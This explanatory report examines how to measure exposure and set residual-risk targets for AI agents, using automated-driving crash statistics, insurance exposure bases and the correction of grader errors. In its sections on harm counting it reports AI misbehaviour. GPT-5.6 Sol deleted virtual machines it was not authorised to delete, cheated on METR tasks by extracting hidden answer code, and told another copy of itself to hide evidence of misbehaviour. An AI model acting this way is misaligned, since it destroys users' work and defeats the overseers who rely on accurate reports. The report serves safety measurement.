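# Measuring exposure and setting residual-risk targets for AI agents

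## How automated driving expresses safety as a rate

Engineers commonly express a machine's safety as a rate. They divide the number of harmful events by the amount of operation in which those events could have happened. For self-driving cars, they count crashes, injuries or deaths per million miles or per hour, and compare the result with the same rate for human drivers on similar roads. A regulator can set a maximum rate before a vehicle goes on sale, and anyone with the crash reports and mileage can later check whether the vehicle stayed below it.

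Nothing comparable exists for AI agents, which now write code, send messages and administer computers for people. Their developers have no agreed way of measuring how much an agent has operated, and there is no public record of how often people do harm in the same work. Driving is the obvious model because automated vehicles already choose their own actions among members of the public, and engineers have worked out the arithmetic in some detail.

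An AI agent is a language model that chooses and carries out its own steps by calling tools. A tool call is one request by the agent to a program, file system, website or other service. A turn is one stretch of agent work between two inputs from the user, and a session is all the turns in one continuing conversation or run. A task is one piece of work with a stated goal, however many sessions it takes. For example, a user might ask an agent on Monday to repair a payroll script, correct the agent twice, and open a new conversation on Tuesday to finish the job. This is one task, with two sessions, four turns and perhaps several hundred tool calls.

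### The terms of a safety rate

Exposure is the amount of operation during which harm could occur, measured in units such as kilometres, hours or trips. A harmful event is an outcome of a stated severity, and the event rate is the number of harmful events divided by exposure. For example, a fleet with two injury crashes in four million kilometres has an event rate of 0.5 injury crashes per million kilometres. The rate depends on the severity and unit chosen, so it means very little unless both are stated.

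A rate also applies only to the conditions in which it was measured. The operating scope is the set of tasks, tools, permissions and environments for which a developer makes a safety claim. In driving, the term is operational design domain. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which contains the EU's approval rules for driverless vehicles, defines it as the conditions a system is designed for, including limits on geography, weather and time of day. The manufacturer sets these limits, and the vehicle has to detect when it is about to cross them and come to a safe stop.

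Residual risk is the risk that remains after all safety measures are in place. Under the EU rules, a vehicle must first pass explicit requirements. At speeds up to 60 km/h, for example, it must avoid a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h. Some collisions will still happen in circumstances that no requirement covers. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024), guidance from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes how a manufacturer should estimate the risk in each such scenario, combine the estimates into one global figure for the operating scope, and compare that figure with a threshold. The guidance cautions that simply adding the scenario risks together can mislead, because the cases that matter are rare and unusual.

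Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, a panel appointed by the federal transport minister, proposed an influential safety threshold in its 2017 report. It said authorities should license automated systems only if they promise to cause less harm overall than the human drivers they replace. This requirement is called a positive risk balance. It allows a system to cause some crashes that no human would have caused, provided that it prevents more. The commission did not specify how large the improvement must be or which human drivers to compare with.

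ISO 21448 is the international standard for hazards that arise when nothing in the vehicle has broken but its design is inadequate for the situation, as when a camera misses a pedestrian in low sunlight. The standard distinguishes the acceptance criterion, which is the level of residual risk that a developer or regulator judges tolerable, from the validation target, which is the amount and result of testing that would show that the vehicle meets the criterion. If the criterion is at most one injury crash per million kilometres, a matching target might be three million kilometres of representative driving with no injury crashes, which would show with 95 per cent confidence that the vehicle meets the criterion.

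Setting the criterion means deciding how much harm people should accept, while setting the target is a matter of statistics, and a fleet can meet the criterion but miss the target. With the numbers just given, a fleet exactly at the limit would pass the test about one time in twenty. A fleet with half the permitted crash rate easily meets the criterion but would fail the test nearly four times in five.

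### From crash reports to a comparison

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, publishes its crash rates and its method, so outsiders can follow the whole calculation. Its latest figures cover 271.3 million miles (about 437 million kilometres) that its cars drove without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta through June 2026.

The first step in calculating a crash rate is to choose how severe a crash must be to count. Light bumps are the most common crashes. In 41 per cent of the vehicle collisions that Waymo reports, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. These crashes are a poor basis for comparing Waymo with human drivers, because Waymo has to report any contact that allegedly causes damage, while most records of human drivers' crashes include only those reported to the police. In the United States, about a third of injury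 crashes and well over half of crashes that damage only property are never reported to the police. Waymo therefore concentrates on crashes in which someone reports an injury, an airbag fires, or someone suffers a serious injury or dies. It counts deaths and serious injuries together because a system that turned serious injuries into deaths would otherwise look safer than it is.

Waymo takes its crash counts from the reports that NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, requires operators of automated vehicles to file. It includes crashes regardless of fault and grades each by the worst injury to anyone involved, inside or outside the car. If another driver runs into the back of a stationary Waymo and hurts their neck, the crash counts. The human figures also include drivers who were not at fault. The newsletter Understanding AI reviewed Waymo's 45 most serious crashes from a period of months.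 It said the clearest case of Waymo's own fault was arguably a crash in Austin in which a front wheel came off, a mechanical failure that did not involve the driving software. A rate based on fault would have excluded most of the data and left every remaining case open to dispute.

A less obvious error is to compare rates that count different events. Suppose two human drivers each cover 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver had a crash after 100. A robotaxi operator records only its own vehicles and miles, so it would count the same kind of collision as one per 100 miles. Comparing that with the human figure of one per 200 makes an equally good driver look twice as bad. National figures for 2022 show 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Waymo counts crashed vehicles for both its own fleet and human drivers.

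Dividing the number of crashes by the distance driven gives crashes per million miles. The inverse, miles per crash, holds the same information but is easy to misread. Increasing it from 750,000 to 1 million removes a quarter of the crashes, while increasing it from 250,000 to 500,000 removes half, even though both add 250,000 miles per crash.

The human crash rate takes the most work to calculate. Waymo starts with police-reported crashes and state estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its cars use, and leaves out freeways. It then reweights the county figures towards the districts where its cars drive most, because dense parts of a city have more crashes per mile. For injury crashes, it also corrects for the 32 per cent that go unreported by counting each reported crash as about 1.47 crashes. The airbag and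 serious-injury benchmarks are not corrected this way, so they probably understate human crash rates slightly.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference | Waymo crashes (implied) | 95% interval for Waymo's rate (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | 183 | 0.58–0.78 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% | 80 | 0.23–0.37 |
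| Airbag deployment in the Waymo vehicle | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% | 13 | 0.03–0.08 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% | 3 | 0.002–0.032 |

The rates and differences are Waymo's published figures. The crash counts are calculated from its percentages and mileage. The intervals are calculated from those counts using the same method as Waymo's own charts, an exact calculation for Poisson counts (counts of independent events that occur at a constant average rate).

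The serious-injury row is based on about three crashes, compared with the 58 expected at the human benchmark rate. With so few events, the rate is imprecise, and its upper limit is more than ten times its lower one. But a small count can still settle a comparison when the gap is this wide. Even the upper limit is only about 15 per cent of the human benchmark, and a fourth crash would have reduced the difference only from 95 to 93 per cent.

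The injury row is based on far more events, and its weakness is the human benchmark. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the human figure drops from 3.77 to about 2.6 and the difference shrinks from 82 to roughly 74 per cent. Waymo concedes that the uncertainty in this correction is hard to quantify and that under-reporting may vary between cities. The interval in the table covers only chance variation in Waymo's own count.

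Breaking the results down further makes each estimate less precise. In a peer-reviewed study of its first 56.7 million miles, to January 2025, Waymo estimated that injury crashes at intersections were reduced by 96 per cent, with an interval from 87 to 99 per cent, and airbag crashes at intersections by 91 per cent, with an interval from 76 to 98 per cent. Breakdowns are still useful because the average hides large differences between crash types. In the figures to June 2026, the reduction is only 48 per cent for front-to-rear injury crashes, which make up nearly half of all injury crashes involving Waymo's cars. Deaths are too rare for a separate estimate. Waymo publishes no fatality comparison because, it says, its cars have not yet driven enough miles to show a significant difference.

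Quartz (2026) reported analysts' objection that the cars travel only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped beforehand. That is accurate, so the figures don't support claims about rural roads or snow. A more serious limit for setting a release criterion is that the 271.3 million miles combine many software versions, and any one version has driven only part of them. Waymo does not offer the crash rates as proof that a version is safe enough. It decides that before release through a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. Waymo uses the crash rates afterward to check whether that process worked.

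### What regulators require

EU law contains a number, but its legal status is weak. Regulation 2022/1426 covers driverless passenger and goods vehicles in predefined areas, vehicles on fixed routes between hubs, and automated valet parking. The manufacturer must show that the vehicle is free of unreasonable risk. The European Commission defines this as a higher overall risk to occupants and other road users than a manually driven vehicle poses in comparable services and situations. A vehicle that is as safe as a manually driven one therefore meets the requirement, whereas a positive risk balance requires it to be safer. The manufacturer sets its own acceptance criteria and derives the validation targets from them. In doing so, it must consider any available data on accidents, the performance of competent and careful drivers, and the state of the art.

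In a footnote to this requirement, the Commission gives 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours, as an indicative criterion that "could be considered" for bringing such vehicles to market. It bases the figure on EU accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. Manufacturers may use another metric or method if they can show that it leads to an absence of unreasonable risk. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) changed several definitions and added technical requirements for valet parking, but it did not change the annex containing the footnote, so the figure should still be there as a non-binding example.

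Ciuffo and colleagues give the number even less weight, calling it "merely one example" and accepting deaths per kilometre or per trip as alternatives. They point out that an average over the whole transport system does not reflect what might be right for a particular vehicle or route. A manufacturer should compare its vehicle with the human-driven service it resembles, such as buses for a shuttle, taxis for a robotaxi, or trucks for hub-to-hub transport. If no truly comparable data exist, the manufacturer may put forward expert judgement instead. This flexibility is sensible for a new technology, but it means that two manufacturers can satisfy the same article of law with criteria that nobody can compare.

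After approval, manufacturers must notify the authorities without delay of safety-critical occurrences and report every year on how the system performs in the field. The guidance sets out what makes a collision critical, such as an airbag deployment or an injury that needs medical assistance. Under the guidance, the yearly report should draw on cumulative distance and operating time, so the authorities receive both the events and the exposure needed to calculate a rate.

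In June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body in which governments agree common vehicle standards, adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. They comprise UN Regulation No. 185, for countries that approve vehicle types before sale and recognise one another's approvals, and a UN Global Technical Regulation, for countries such as the United States that carry agreed provisions into their own national rules. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, an automated system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver, a stricter standard than the average driver. Manufacturers must also run an audited safety management system over the automated system's whole life, equip vehicles to store safety-relevant data, and monitor and report performance after deployment.

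According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the proposal for the Global Technical Regulation requires manufacturers to compile a safety case with evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads. A new vehicle has hardly any public mileage when it comes up for approval, so the decision cannot be based on a measured crash rate. That rate becomes available later, through the monitoring duty.

### Why distance works as a unit, and where it fails

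Distance is a useful denominator because it is available for both machines and humans. Cars have odometers, and US states estimate how far people drive in each county. A robotaxi company knows its own mileage exactly and the human mileage only approximately, but the human total is so large that chance variation in the human crash count hardly matters. Using an earlier set of its own figures, Waymo shows that once the benchmark population has driven more than about 100 million miles, further human miles make almost no difference to the confidence interval.

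Distance is also a fair proxy for the opportunity to do harm, because each additional kilometre brings more junctions, pedestrians and oncoming cars. A fleet that drives twice as far in the same district should have roughly twice as many crashes if it drives no better. Crash outcomes fall into categories that existed long before driverless cars. American police grade injuries on a common scale, on which A means an incapacitating injury and K a death. Airbag deployment can be recorded without anyone judging how bad the crash was.

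The risk per mile varies widely with where the car is driven. On Waymo's adjusted benchmarks, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco, 3.4 times the Phoenix rate of 1.95. Waymo's own rates are much closer together, at 0.67 in San Francisco and 0.56 in Phoenix. Its reduction against human drivers is therefore 90 per cent in San Francisco but 71 per cent in Phoenix, and it could raise its overall percentage by moving cars from Phoenix to San Francisco, even if their driving did not improve. Freeway miles differ from city miles too, because speeds are high and there are no crossings. Waymo excludes freeways from the comparison until it has driven enough miles on them for a separate one.

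Counting hours instead would not remove the difficulty, because vehicles travel at different speeds. At the EU's indicative rate of one death per ten million hours, a shuttle that averages 25 km/h could cause one death per 250 million kilometres, while a truck that averages 80 km/h could cause one per 800 million. The same hourly criterion therefore allows the shuttle more than three times as many deaths per kilometre.

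Empty robotaxis raise a further doubt about distance as a measure of exposure, because a car driving to its next customer adds mileage with no occupant who could be injured. Waymo answers that injuries to people outside the car count too, and that airbag crashes, which do not depend on who is aboard, have fallen by a similar proportion. This answer is persuasive for these figures, but only because data were available on a second outcome that empty seats do not affect.

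The usual remedy is to split the exposure by district, road type or time of day and compare human and automated crash rates within each category. This requires human records that can be split the same way, and they often lack the detail. Crash rates are higher late at night, but the human mileage figures are annual averages, so Waymo cannot adjust for time of day. Crash records give some information about which drivers had been drinking, but nobody records how many miles people drive drunk, so crash rates cannot be calculated separately for drunk and sober drivers.

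## Which events to count as harm, and how to detect them

Waymo could choose from established categories of crash outcomes, but there are no such categories for the failures of AI agents, which range from an unfinished report to a deleted database. One way to sort them is a five-level severity ladder. The examples in the table come from a hypothetical service whose agents repair software and administer databases for business customers, completing 100,000 tasks a month.

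| Level | What counts | Example from the illustrative service |
|---|---|---|
| Task failure | The agent does not achieve the stated goal | The agent cannot fix a bug and leaves the code unchanged |
| Breach | The agent disobeys an instruction or exceeds its permissions | The agent opens customer records that it had no permission to read |
| Harmful action caught or reversed | The action would have caused a loss if nobody had stopped or undone it | The agent deletes a table, and an engineer restores it before any customer needs it |
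| Realised loss | Someone loses money, working time, data or privacy | A faulty change takes a customer's online shop down for an afternoon |
| Severe or irreversible loss | The loss is very large, or nobody can undo it | The agent deletes a live database and its only backup |

An incident can skip some of these levels. An agent can breach an instruction and still complete its task, or follow every instruction and still cause a loss. The service should therefore record every level that a task reaches. If it recorded only the worst one, the breach rate would omit breaches that led to a loss.

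### Why each level needs its own rate

Task failure is the easiest level to measure, because benchmarks already report it, but it is a poor guide to harm. An agent that stops before deleting a database because the instruction looks wrong fails its task but harms nobody. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a system which notices a gap in its reasoning and hands the problem to a person has behaved reliably. They also want definitions of failure to cover unauthorised actions, privacy breaches and unsafe use of tools, all of which can occur even when the result is correct. Giving agents wider permissions, for example, could reduce task failures while increasing harm.

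Breaches need their own rate because they can become more common while a model improves in other ways. In coding tests, GPT-5.6 went beyond the user's intent more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely, according to OpenAI's system card (the safety report that accompanies the model). In one internal case, a user authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines (computers simulated in software). When the agent could not find them, it chose three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that some unsaved work might be gone. This was clearly a breach, but whether it was also a realised loss depends on what was on the machines, which may not be recorded in the agent's log.

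If a harmful action is caught, whether it should count towards a release criterion depends on what caught it. An action blocked by the service's own permission system adds nothing to the residual risk. A deletion that a customer happens to notice and reverse is more worrying, because the next customer may not notice. The service should count these cases separately.

Breaches are more frequent than losses, so their rate can be estimated much sooner, and a rise in it is a useful early warning. But the breach rate can't replace a measured rate of loss, because the ratio between the two can change. If the illustrative service starts making hourly backups, realised losses will fall even if breaches continue at the same rate. If it then gives its agents access to payment systems, each breach becomes more dangerous.

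### Frequency and severity

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures how often an agent violates constraints separately from how severe the violations are. The compliance score is the share of tasks with no violation of a fixed list of constraints, such as verifying a customer's identity or refunding the correct amount. For the harm score, a language model grades the severity of violations, and the worst one in each task receives a weight of 0.25 if it is low, 0.5 if it is medium and 1 if it is high. The harm score is 1 minus the average weight across tasks with a violation. Tasks without violations are left out of the average so that a large number of them cannot make the violations look less severe.

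Multiplying the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity weight gives a single measure of risk. Suppose one agent violates a constraint in 4 per cent of tasks, always at low severity, and another does so in 1 per cent, always at high severity. Both have a risk of 0.01, so readers need the separate frequency and severity scores to tell them apart.

Rabanser and colleagues also calculate an overall reliability score by averaging an agent's consistency, predictability and robustness. They leave safety out because the worst harms are rare and an average would hide them. An agent that behaved safely 99 per cent of the time and caused a catastrophe the other 1 per cent could still score well. They instead treat safety as a hard constraint that rules out any decline. Their risk product has the same problem as an average, because it counts a violation of the highest severity only four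 times as much as a minor one. Few customers would consider a destroyed database equivalent to four minor breaches. Reporting a separate rate for each severity level avoids choosing such weights.

One study tested 15 models on simulated airline customer service, among other tasks. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation, and the newest models committed far fewer violations than older ones. High-severity violations were rare. But the airline test has 26 tasks, which the agents ran five times each, so it is far too small to estimate the rate of events that happen a few times in 100,000 tasks.

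### Misbehaviour in everyday coding work

Records of agents in everyday use provide much larger samples. In *Wink*, Nanda, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied coding agents that thousands of developers use at Meta. They read hundreds of trajectories (step-by-step records of an agent's reasoning, tool calls and their results) that users had marked "Dislike", and derived categories of misbehaviour from them. They then set up a language model as a classifier for each category and ran the classifiers on about 42,800 trajectories, sampled at random from five weeks of use.

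| Misbehaviour | Share of trajectories | Closest level on the severity ladder |
|---|---|---|
| Did not follow instructions | 15.95% | Task failure or breach |
| Repeated tool-call failures | 14.02% | Task failure |
| Unrequested changes | 6.62% | Breach |
| Loops of repeated actions | 5.21% | Task failure |
| Any of these | 29.2% | |

The shares total more than 29.2 per cent because one trajectory can contain several kinds of misbehaviour. The last column is an interpretation, since the study did not record losses. An unrequested change might be an extra comment that a developer deletes in seconds or an edit that breaks a product, and the study counts both the same. The 29.2 per cent is therefore a rate of misbehaviour, and the rate of realised loss could be a tiny fraction of it.

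The combined figure can also hide changes in opposite directions. Claude Opus 4.5 made unrequested changes in a smaller share of trajectories than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (5.20 against 6.55 per cent), but it looped more often (3.59 against 2.18 per cent).

Nanda and colleagues required at least 80 per cent precision, so at least four in five flagged trajectories contain the misbehaviour. They do not report recall, the share of all misbehaviour that the classifiers find. The true prevalence could therefore be lower than 29.2 per cent because of false alarms, or higher because of missed cases. Precision falls as the event becomes rarer, so a classifier that works well for common misbehaviour may be nearly useless for detecting rare, serious harm.

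### How scoring rules change the result

Even when a grader identifies every event correctly, someone has to decide how to score each one. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do, faced this problem in June when evaluating GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). It was estimating the model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

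METR normally scores cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting the cheating attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, but removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust.

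A time horizon measures capability rather than harm, but a harm rate depends on similar choices. Suppose the illustrative service's agents take 30 harmful actions in a month of 100,000 tasks, and staff reverse 20 of them before anyone suffers a loss. The rate is 30 per 100,000 tasks if every harmful action counts and 10 per 100,000 if only realised losses do. Excluding the 20 tasks with reversed actions from the data also gives about 10, but it hides how much the result depends on staff catching harmful actions in time. A developer should choose the counting rule before seeing the data and also publish the counts that other rules would give.

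### Correcting for the grader's errors

Reading 100,000 trajectories a month would take a very large staff, so a language model has to grade most of them. The grader's sensitivity is the share of harmful events that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless tasks that it leaves unflagged. Suppose the illustrative service has a true rate of 10 realised losses per 100,000 tasks, and its grader has 80 per cent sensitivity and 99.9 per cent specificity. The grader flags 8 of the 10 losses. It also flags 0.1 per cent of the 99,990 harmless tasks, or about 100 of them. The flagged rate is about 108 per 100,000, nearly eleven times the true rate, and only 8 of those flags are real losses.

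If the developer knows the grader's error rates, it can work backwards to the true rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The numerator subtracts false alarms from the flagged rate, and the division corrects for missed events. Here the result is (0.00108 + 0.999 − 1) ÷ (0.8 + 0.999 − 1), which is about 0.0001, or 10 per 100,000.

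The correction becomes unstable when most flags are false alarms, because it then takes the difference between two nearly equal numbers. Suppose the developer believes the specificity is 99.9 per cent. If it is really 99.89 per cent, the grader would flag about 118 tasks per 100,000, and the formula would return a rate of 22.5 per 100,000. If it is really 99.91 per cent, the formula would return −2.5 per 100,000, which is impossible.

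Developers estimate sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, a sample of cases that people have labelled. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, about 200 labelled cases are enough for an interval less than ten percentage points wide. That may be adequate for a benchmark score, but it is far too wide for a rate of 0.01 per cent, or 10 per 100,000. By their variance formula, if developers labelled 10,000 harmless tasks from the illustrative service, uncertainty in specificity alone would still leave a standard error of about 40 per 100,000. Reducing it to 2.5 per 100,000 would take about 2.5 million labels.

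A weak grader flags harmful and harmless tasks at almost the same rate, so its sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1. The formula then divides by a number close to zero, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the confidence interval can widen sharply.

For rare harm, having people check every flag is more practical. In the illustrative service, this means reviewing 108 tasks a month, finding the 8 real losses and dividing by the sensitivity of 0.8 to estimate 10 losses in total. This estimate depends on the grader's sensitivity but not its specificity. Sampling unflagged tasks would barely help measure sensitivity, because a random sample of 1,000 would have only about a 1 in 50 chance of including either of the two missed losses. The developer instead has to test the grader on known harmful cases that resemble the harm that occurs in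 real use.

Sensitivity can be far below 80 per cent. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) ran simulated conversations through a deployed ordering agent for a Singapore coffee brand and compared its automated pass/fail check with human review of the transcripts. In one batch, the check caught 2 of 9 recurring problems. In a larger batch of 100 conversations, it flagged nothing, while human review confirmed 23 defects. The correction formula cannot help there because it returns zero or a negative number when nothing is flagged.

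Part of the cause was poor design. In a set of 220 conversations, the language model that graded them wrote 125 notes about suspected bugs, and 114 were about problems with order confirmation or the shopping cart. Its scoring sheet had no category for such problems, so it filed 113 of them under "brand voice". The pass/fail check did not use those scores anyway, and depended only on crashes, missing replies and a few fixed rules.

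Other problems are hard to see because they span several turns. In one test, a customer with a full cart mentions a dairy allergy and then tells the agent to confirm the order. The agent's last reply may look fine, and the grader can see the danger only by comparing the allergy with the contents of the cart. Zhang and colleagues suggest showing the grader what changed between turns, such as the cart before and after. Their conversations deliberately included many problems of this kind, so the check would probably catch a larger share of problems in ordinary use.

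Human labels have errors too. When two people independently labelled 80 of these conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9, but only 8 conversations were on both lists. A calibration set labelled by one person could therefore make a grader look more sensitive than it is, because the hardest cases, which both the person and the grader miss, would not be counted as the grader's misses.

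### Harm that surfaces late or never

An agent can introduce a security flaw that nobody exploits for months, whereas a car crash is usually obvious at once. If 60 per cent of the illustrative service's losses are discovered within 30 days, a rate calculated at that point would be 6 per 100,000 tasks instead of 10. A new version of the agent would also look safer than the old one because there had been less time to discover its mistakes. The service can avoid this by counting, for each version, only the losses discovered within a fixed period after each task, such as 90 days. If it knows what share of losses is normally discovered by then, it can divide the count by that share to estimate the total.

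Developers never learn of some of the harm their agents cause. Customers may not notice a corrupted record, or may not realise that an agent changed it, and a company may prefer to keep an embarrassing loss private. Waymo can correct the human injury-crash rate for unreported crashes because there is an estimate of the share that goes unreported, but no comparable estimate exists for agents. Even staff at an AI company can miss incidents. IT Brief UK reported that OpenAI's monitor of its internal coding agents flagged every interaction that employees had reported, as well as others they had not.

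Agents may also hide what they have done. According to METR, incidents that OpenAI shared during the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation included attempts by the model to instruct another instance of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR warns that if future models show much less misbehaviour, they may have learned to evade detection. A flag rate can fall because agents do less harm or because detection misses more of it, and it is impossible to tell which from the flags alone. Backups, payment records and access logs that the agent cannot alter provide an independent check.

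Public incident databases omit unreported harm, so their count is a lower bound on the number of harmful events once editors have removed duplicates and incidents that an agent did not cause. Pan and colleagues use incident reports to classify causes but do not calculate rates from them, because the reports rarely state how much the systems operated. If the number of entries doubles, agents may have become more dangerous, or people may have used them more or reported more incidents.

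With the missing exposure data, the count would give a minimum rate. If a database listed 3 losses from the illustrative service in a month, the observed rate would be at least 3 per 100,000 tasks. Because a release criterion sets a maximum rate, this minimum could provide evidence that an agent exceeds the limit, but a low minimum could not show that the agent stays below it. Pan and colleagues call for registries that publish the number of deployed systems, hours of work or tool calls alongside the incidents.

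## Choosing the unit of exposure: action, turn, session, task or hour

Even if registries published agents' working hours and tool calls alongside the incidents, someone would still have to choose which of the two to divide by to calculate an incident rate. *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) argues that driving is the one use of AI where this problem largely does not exist. In hiring, an estimated 99 per cent of Fortune 500 companies use applicant-tracking software, but nobody knows how many individual hiring decisions AI shapes, which is the number needed to calculate a rate of discrimination.

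Santoro considers medicine the hardest case and describes three possible denominators. The smallest is the model inference, which is any output the system produces, even if no clinician sees it. The next is the AI-assisted decision, in which the system makes a recommendation and a clinician responds. The largest is the patient encounter, which counts if an AI system is active at any point during it. Suppose AI contributes to 4 injuries in 1,000 hospital stays, during which it produces 200,000 outputs and clinicians respond to 4,000 recommendations. The injury rate is 4 per 1,000 encounters, 1 per 1,000 decisions or 0.02 per 1,000 inferences.

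Agents offer even more choices of unit, because their work can be counted in calls, turns, sessions or tasks, or measured by time. Rules for counting harmful events are more developed than rules for measuring exposure. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) contains 487 records, and in 380 of them the agent itself acted. It specifies when a security flaw and its later exploitation count as one record or two.

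### What insurers ask of a unit

Insurers have dealt with the problem of choosing a unit of exposure since at least the 1920s, because they charge per unit of risk. They call the unit an exposure base, and Werner and Modlin's textbook on insurance pricing gives three tests for a good one.

The first is that expected losses should be proportional to the number of units. A house insured for two years should have twice the expected claims of the same house insured for one. A $200,000 house has higher expected claims than a $100,000 house, but not necessarily twice as high. Werner and Modlin therefore prefer to count house-years and treat the amount insured as a separate factor in the price.

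The second test is practicality: the unit should be objective, inexpensive to record and easy to verify. For product liability, the ideal unit would be the number of a company's products in use, but most manufacturers know only how many they have sold, so insurers use sales instead. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *Ratemaking* (2001), an older textbook, says that even the most reasonable measure is "of no use if it cannot be accurately determined".

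The third test is consistency with existing practice. American insurers price workplace injury insurance by payroll, so a company that pays higher wages pays more for the same number of workers doing the same job. In the 1980s many employers and unions wanted to switch to hours worked, but insurers kept payroll, partly because of the cost of changing. *Exposure Bases Revisited* (Bouska, 1989) explains that an insurer changing units may have to collect both for at least a year, because its past data use the old unit and its new prices need the new one. Agent developers have little past data to convert, so changing units will probably never be easier for them than it is now.

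Bouska also requires that a unit be hard to manipulate, both for the customer and for the insurer's own staff, who sometimes understate exposure to offer a lower price. Insurance customers want to report little exposure because they pay for each unit. Agent developers have the opposite incentive, because reporting more exposure enlarges the denominator and lowers the event rate.

Comparing agents with people adds a fifth test, which insurers don't need: it must be possible to count the same unit for human work.

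No unit captures risk exactly. Car insurers charge by the month, although a car is almost perfectly safe in a locked garage and very dangerous on a crowded street with a drunk driver. Bouska calls the exposure base a proxy for the true exposure, which changes constantly and depends on too many things to measure. Insurers choose one factor as the unit and use others, such as the driver's age and the district, to set the price per unit. A developer can similarly choose one thing to count and calculate separate rates for different conditions.

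### How the candidates compare

The table applies the tests to nine possible units. It has no column for existing practice because published studies of agents do not use a common unit. The verdicts are judgements, and some would change with the type of work.

| Unit | Proportional to expected harm? | Easy to record? | Hard to inflate? | Countable for people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token or model call | Weakly | Yes | No | No |
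| Tool call | Weakly | Yes | No | Rarely |
| Consequential action | Closely, within one type of action | Only after classification | Mostly | Often, from system logs |
| Turn | Poorly | Yes | No | No |
| Session | Poorly | Often only within one product | No | No |
| Task | Fairly well, if tasks are similar | Yes, if the start and end are clear | Partly | Yes |
| Running hour | Well for continuous duties | Yes, if idle time is excluded | Partly | Yes |
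| Hour of equivalent human work | Moderately | No, it needs an estimate | Partly | Yes |
| User-year or organisation-year | Weakly | Yes | Mostly | Yes |

Tokens are the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes. Providers already count them for billing, but the count is easy to inflate. An agent that reasons longer before each step uses more tokens, so its rate of damage per token falls even if it does just as much damage.

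Tool calls are closer to the harm, because they are how an agent affects anything outside its conversation. Some of the best public data on them come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which examined a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made through the company's public API. Only 0.8 per cent of the calls, or about 8,000, appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. The denominator of a rate per tool call therefore consists almost entirely of reversible actions.

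The 0.8 per cent figure is uncertain. Anthropic's model Claude classified the calls, and privacy rules prevented staff from inspecting the underlying data, although they checked the method against internal data where they could. If Claude had wrongly marked 0.4 per cent of the reversible calls as irreversible, about half of the 8,000 would be errors. Claude also could not tell real actions from simulated ones, so some of the financial trades in the sample may never have taken place.

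Because Anthropic sampled individual calls, deployments that make many calls are over-represented. An agent that makes 200 calls to edit files counts 200 times as much as one that finishes its work in a single call. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the sample. The 0.8 per cent is a share of all calls, and the share in a typical deployment could be quite different.

If exposure is counted in turns, each turn adds one unit to the denominator, however long it lasts. In Anthropic's data from Claude Code, its coding agent, the median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but in early January 2026 the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes, at least 60 times as long.

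The number of turns in a job also depends on how people supervise the agent, since a turn ends when the user interrupts or the agent stops to ask a question. New users interrupted in about 5 per cent of turns and experienced users in about 9 per cent. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. An agent that asks more questions takes more turns to do the same job, so its rate of harm per turn falls even if the questions prevent no harm.

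Sessions have a similar weakness, and developers often cannot count them outside their own products. Anthropic, for example, cannot reliably tell which API requests belong to the same session. Even when a product records sessions, their length may depend on little more than when someone closed the window.

*Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (Pinto, 2026) followed Claude Code as it diagnosed eight database failures in a company's marketing-message system. The 27 sessions included about 3,000 tool calls and lasted 410 hours in total. But Pinto measured each session from its first event to its last, and sessions stayed open across working days. If each call had taken a minute, including the reasoning before it, the agent would have worked for only about 50 of those hours. One loss during the study would then mean a rate of 2.4 per 1,000 hours of session time but 20 per 1,000 hours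 of actual work.

Recording only active time would fix that problem but leave others. Anthropic offers a mode of Claude Opus 4.6 that generates output 2.5 times faster. If the model did the same job and made the same mistakes in that mode, its hourly event rate would be higher. Differences in speed also complicate comparisons with people. If an agent divides its work among five copies that run at once, the developer must also decide whether to count an hour of that work as one hour or five.

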